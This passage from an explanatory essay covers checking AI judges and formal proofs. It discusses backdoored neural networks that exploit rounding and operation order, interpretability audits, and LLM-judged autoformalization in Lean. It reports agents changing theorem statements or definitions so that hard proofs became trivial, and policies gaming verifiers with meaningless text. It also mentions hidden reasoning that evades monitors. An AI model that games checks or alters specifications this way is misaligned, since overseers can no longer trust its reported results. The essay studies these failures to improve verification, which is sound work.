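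They then tested eight analysis methods on five backdoored networks. All eight caught the easiest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of operations. All eight missed the hardest one, as well as a backdoor that depends on precision. (The hardest one was never triggered in the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a sound analyzer should still find it, because people rarely know every order their software might use.)

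Imarabou's exact arithmetic makes a proof about the exact network more reliable, but it doesn't solve this problem because people run the rounded network. By contrast, the proof for a packet filter is about the machine code that the processor executes. Szász and colleagues suggest that a sound proof would have to follow the precision and order of operations of one specific, predictable system, but large networks usually run on parallel hardware, where the order can vary from run to run.

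Someone had to build these backdoors deliberately. For an honestly trained network, a developer could reduce the risk by proving a property with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. This would not be enough if the network came from a stranger, the situation proof-carrying code was designed for.

### What could anyone prove about a judge?

Proofs about networks are most useful when the network is a small part of a system with a precise goal. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a network that controls a car's braking. An analyzer can prove that the network brakes hard enough whenever a stated condition holds. A separate proof about how the car and the one in front move can then show that they never collide.

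A language-model judge is far larger than the networks in SoundnessBench. The biggest fully connected ones have about three million weights and take only ten numbers as input. Within its limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved at most 45% of the ordinary problems from networks with one convolutional layer, and 17.5% in the same mode for networks with three. Some of the remaining problems may have counterexamples that nobody has found. Analyzers can handle larger networks if the range of inputs is small enough, but a judge can have billions of weights and read thousands of words. A judge is also a transformer. Two of the tools didn't support the transformers in SoundnessBench, which represent each piece of their input with only 16 numbers.

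The size of certificates is a further obstacle. It depends on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a full proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. Researchers are still trying to make proofs smaller, for example in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). But Isac and colleagues note that a method that always produced short certificates would show that NP equals coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem in complexity theory, and most experts expect that they are not.

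Even with larger and faster analyzers, researchers would still have to specify what to prove. The natural property for a judge is "every wrong answer gets a low score", but most tasks that people give to neural judges have no formula for what counts as wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty even in image recognition, where no mathematical definition separates realistic images from meaningless arrays of pixels, so researchers usually prove properties only for small regions around known examples.

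Weaker properties do have exact definitions. Three kinds that researchers already study in other networks could be adapted to a judge:

| Kind of property | Possible version for a judge | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list never changes the verdict | Whether the original verdict was right |
| Equivalence | A compressed copy of the judge gives the same verdicts as the original | Whether the original judge is sound |
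| Rule for the task | The judge never accepts an answer made only of punctuation | Every other kind of wrong answer |

Robustness can conflict with soundness. Adding "not" to an argument is a small change to the text, but a good judge should often change its verdict in response. A useful proof of robustness would therefore need a list of changes that never affect whether an answer is right, and compiling that list requires judgment.

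Policies have learned to get meaningless text past their verifiers, a problem that a rule like the one about punctuation would address. A proof that the judge follows the rule would hold for every prover, including one trained against the judge. But a short program that rejects the answers the rule covers before the judge sees them gives the same guarantee and takes minutes to write. People can state only a few properties of a judge's input exactly, and for those, filtering is usually easier than proving something about billions of weights.

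### Interpretability as an audit

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal calculations to learn how it produces its output. For a judge, this might show whether a low score came from a gap in the proof or from clumsy wording. The judge's written explanation isn't enough to establish this, because a model can give a reason that didn't affect its verdict. A complete account of the judge's mechanisms would be the closest equivalent to reading a kernel's source code.

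Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such accounts. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that complete accounts had proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

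Partial methods have made more progress. Anthropic's monitors for deployed models use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They are increasingly needed because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A second verifier that only reads a judge's written analysis, as DeepSeek's does, has no access to this reasoning.

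Unlike Marabou, these methods work on large language models and don't need a formula for correctness. But they only provide evidence about the cases someone examined, and don't guarantee how a model behaves on all inputs. If an audit finds that a judge rewards confident wording, its developers have good reason to distrust it. The judge may still have a problem even if the audit finds nothing wrong, because the tool may have missed it.

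If the tool that translates internal activity into text is a trained model, its translations need checking too. The judge's own explanations would be a poor reference for checking them, because the tool is supposed to reveal when those explanations are wrong.

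## Formal proofs whose statements are checked by language models

Lean's kernel can check a proof, but someone first has to state the theorem in Lean. In AI mathematics a language model often does this translation, called autoformalization. The kernel then checks the proof, and another language model judges whether the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. This combines a small trusted checker with a neural verifier, and a mistake by either can leave the intended theorem unproved.

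### A theorem with an impossible hypothesis

Suppose someone writes that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. This is false, because 3^(x+2) is 9 × 3^x, or 45. But it becomes a true theorem if a translator writes it in Lean like this:

```
theorem power_claim (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and no x satisfies the hypothesis. An "if A, then B" statement is true when A never holds, so Lean's kernel is right to accept a proof of it. The original claim was about real numbers, where x is about 1.46, and it is still false.

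In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) changed 45 to 51 in a correct step of reasoning to see whether a translator called Kimina would preserve the error. Kimina had made x a real number when translating the correct step, but it made x a natural number in the altered one, so the altered step became provable.

A mistranslation can also turn a substantive theorem into a trivial one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives the example of the extreme value theorem, which implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches a maximum. Formally, there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes "for every y there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

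A mistranslation is dangerous when it makes the theorem easier, because a prover that can't prove the real claim may prove the easier one. Mistranslations that produce false statements do less harm, because nobody can prove those statements and the mistake tends to come to light. Cornish and colleagues found that translators fine-tuned for Lean often turned invalid steps into provable theorems, and that the ones best at translating correct steps did this most. General-purpose models did it less, probably because developers train the specialized translators to produce provable Lean statements.

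### Two judges for 227 statements

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied only the translation step, not proofs. It used 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, could get a draft from another model, look up definitions, and read Lean's error messages. It produced a statement that compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, for 198 of the 227 (87.2%).

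Zhang and colleagues had no answer key, because the textbooks contain no Lean and a claim can have several correct translations. They therefore had two models from different families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare each compiled statement with the original and grade it from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful only if both models gave it at least 9. The agent's score fell to 131 of the 227 (57.7%).

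Much of this gap came from the error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean's feedback, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. The agent kept changing its statement until it compiled, and some of those changes altered the meaning.

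### How accurate the judges were

To test the two-judge rule, three people graded translations by a different system, Aristotle, for a random sample of 60 statements. One translation was missing. The rule agreed with the majority of the three people on 54 of the other 59 (91.5%):

| | People: faithful | People: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accepted it | 44 | 2 |
| At least one judge rejected it | 3 | 4 |
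| It didn't compile | 0 | 6 |

People confirmed 96% of the rule's acceptances but only 77% of its rejections, even with statements that didn't compile counted among the rejections. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule rarely accepts an unfaithful translation and is more likely to reject a faithful one.

That describes how reliable an acceptance is, which depends partly on how good the translator is. The false-accept rate looks worse, since the judges accepted two of the six unfaithful translations that compiled. Six is too few for a reliable estimate, but the agent's results give a better one. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations, which suggests that about six of all 131 accepted translations were unfaithful. The judges rejected 54 others that people also considered unfaithful, so the agent's translations had a false-accept rate of roughly 9%.

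Gemini, the second judge, accepted all but 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because different models share errors.

### What people found in the rejections

The same three people, two of them authors of the paper, reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the judges' test. The majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. If the majority was right, the agent's mistakes account for at least 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap.

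The reviewers often disagreed. One accepted 22 of the 67 statements, while another accepted only 8. They gave scores of 10, 5 and 2 to the statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In ordinary mathematics some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of those matrices as the zero matrix. Under that convention, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Someone who doesn't know the convention can miss this even if they read every symbol correctly.

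Lean also showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the two reviews. One dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the claim is false.

In October Zhang and colleagues added two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The judge accepted 83.3% of the statements for each translator and rejected 54 translations that compiled. Two other language models reviewed those rejections, attributing only four to errors by the translator and the other 50 to mistakes by the judge, flawed textbook statements, or both.

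One of the reviewers, Opus 5.5, was judging some of its own work, and in an earlier test the reviewers' procedure had missed about one in six errors that people had confirmed. But part of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers. Lean proved that the two translations were equivalent in nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

A judge's rejections can become less reliable when fewer translations are unfaithful, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of its rejections are correct. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so their true error rate is unknown.

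### 97% by machine, 67% by hand

Other judges have accepted many incorrect translations. Herald, another translator, scored 97% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, when one model translated its Lean back into English and another compared the result with the original. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, reproduced the 97%, then checked the translations by hand and found only 67% correct.

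If the manual check was right, 33% of the translations were wrong and the judge must have accepted at least 30 of those 33 percentage points, a false-accept rate of at least about 91%. One possible reason is that a model translating back into English may describe a familiar theorem instead of the Lean it was given.

### Replacing part of the judgment

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use logic for the final comparison. Their procedure has four steps:

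1. A model translates a text into formal logic.
2. It translates the result back into English.
3. It translates that English into logic again, without seeing the original text.
4. A solver, which is an ordinary program, decides whether the two formal versions are equivalent.

Suppose a rule has an exception that the model leaves out of its first formal translation. The English made from that translation won't mention the exception, so the second formal version won't include it either, and the solver will find the two versions equivalent. In fact, if the translations into English and back are perfect, every first translation passes, right or wrong. The test is still somewhat informative, perhaps because a model that mistranslates a rule once often does so again. In a trial on Texas traffic and wildlife law, after attempts at repair, a separate language model found a serious mismatch in meaning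 in 16% of the rules that passed, compared with 29% of those that failed.

Deciding equivalence is also harder in Lean than in the simpler logic used for these laws. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent and succeeded with 113, but whether the other 70 are equivalent is unknown.

Mohammad and Sheikh instead test what a translation implies. A model writes probes that should or shouldn't follow from the intended claim, and Lean tries to prove or refute that each one follows from the translation. For example, the extreme value theorem applies only to nonempty sets. If a translator omits that condition, the translation implies that the empty set contains a maximum point, which would expose the mistake.

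They report that this caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a language-model judge at the same 3% false-alarm rate. This is a workshop paper, and the researchers had inserted most of the errors in that test using fixed rules. The method also has difficulty with statements that are true but trivial. Anything Lean can prove follows from every statement, so the trivial version of the extreme value theorem implies everything the real one does. The probes can distinguish the two versions only if Lean fails to prove those consequences by other means. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their equivalence test by requiring each proof to use the statement it started from.

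Mei and Douglas (2026) are translating a large reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, they add two mechanical checks to the usual language-model judges. In the numerical check, a program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. In the vacuity check, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. This check would flag the theorem about 3^x = 5 if its proof showed that no such x exists.

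The vacuity check found one error that every judge in the comparison had missed. The reference work lists the zeros of a certain function by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed a list ordered by real part. No such list exists, because some zeros have arbitrarily small positive real parts, so none comes first. Lean had accepted a proof of the theorem, which was vacuous because its assumption could never hold.

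In the dataset from *Beyond Compilation*, 1.9% of the translations that passed all of Mei and Douglas's checks were labelled incorrect, compared with 4.4% of those that passed GPT-5.5 alone. But their checks also flagged 38% of the translations labelled correct, while GPT-5.5 flagged 11%. Many of these flags were justified. The numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and all 41 had real defects, usually because the textbook's own claim was false.

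The numerical check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is the intended one. If a translator restricts a formula to too small a range, the formula is still true at every sample point. The check also can't evaluate most limits or infinite sums. The vacuity check needs a finished proof, and it can miss contradictory hypotheses if the proof doesn't use the contradiction.

### What each part of the result rests on

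In *Beyond Compilation*, the figure of 87.2% rests on Lean, which checked that the statements were well formed. The figure of 57.7% also depends on two neural judges, and the finding that 54 of the 67 rejections were justified depends on three people. If a prover went on to prove an accepted statement, the responsibilities would be:

| Part of the result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement follows from Lean's axioms | The kernel |
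| The Lean statement matches the original text | The neural judges, unless a person compares the two |
| The definitions behind the statement are right | Whoever reviewed them, which for Mathlib means its human reviewers |
| The original text is the claim that someone wanted | A person |

Unless the kernel has a bug, the first row holds no matter what the prover does. The evidence that the judges are reliable comes from translators that weren't trying to fool them. If developers rewarded a model whenever the kernel accepted its proof and the judges accepted its statement, the model could learn to write easy theorems that the judges mistake for hard ones.

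A person can prevent this by fixing the statement before the prover starts, as Lean's Comparator tool requires. The definitions the statement uses must be fixed too. *h1* (2026), which tests AI on open mathematics problems, warns that a prover can make the theorem trivial by editing one of them.

### When a person can read the statement

A person can check a formal statement by reading it if it is short and uses familiar definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Its formal proof has over 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic, so a reader can check that line and let the kernel check the proof.

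Other short statements depend on a large tree of definitions. In *h1*, one Lean version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem, was false because a definition omitted the standard condition that any two different points can be separated. Someone reading only the final line would not have seen the mistake.

Even careful experts make mistakes when they translate theorems into formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. Most of the 50 were also the easy cases, since 36 needed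 only definitions that Mathlib already had. Of the 207 papers the team considered, 30 would have required a major research project just to define the terms.

Small error rates add up in a large tree. The Texas laws needed nearly 200 formal terms, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check translations by hand at that scale.

A team can still read the whole tree of definitions behind a statement if the result is important enough. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem in quantum complexity theory. One of the original proof's authors checked the main statements, and the team reviewed the definitions behind them down to Lean's basic concepts. The review was necessary because the agents sometimes changed a statement when its proof was difficult. In one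 case, the agents had to prove that an operator equals a certain expression, but an early draft simply defined the operator as that expression.

The length of the proof matters much less. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) has 1.9 million lines. Its authors don't expect anyone to read all of them, but they do expect people to check the definitions, hypotheses and quantifiers. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) makes that checking easier by keeping the final statements separate from the proof files.

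AI auditors can further reduce how much people have to read, and people don't always have to trust them. If an auditor flags a statement as possibly false, it can write a disproof in Lean for the kernel to check. Researchers used a Lean counterexample to confirm the mistake in the formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture. But an auditor that finds no mistakes can't produce a comparable proof that there are none, so people still have to rely on a neural model's judgment for any definitions that nobody read.
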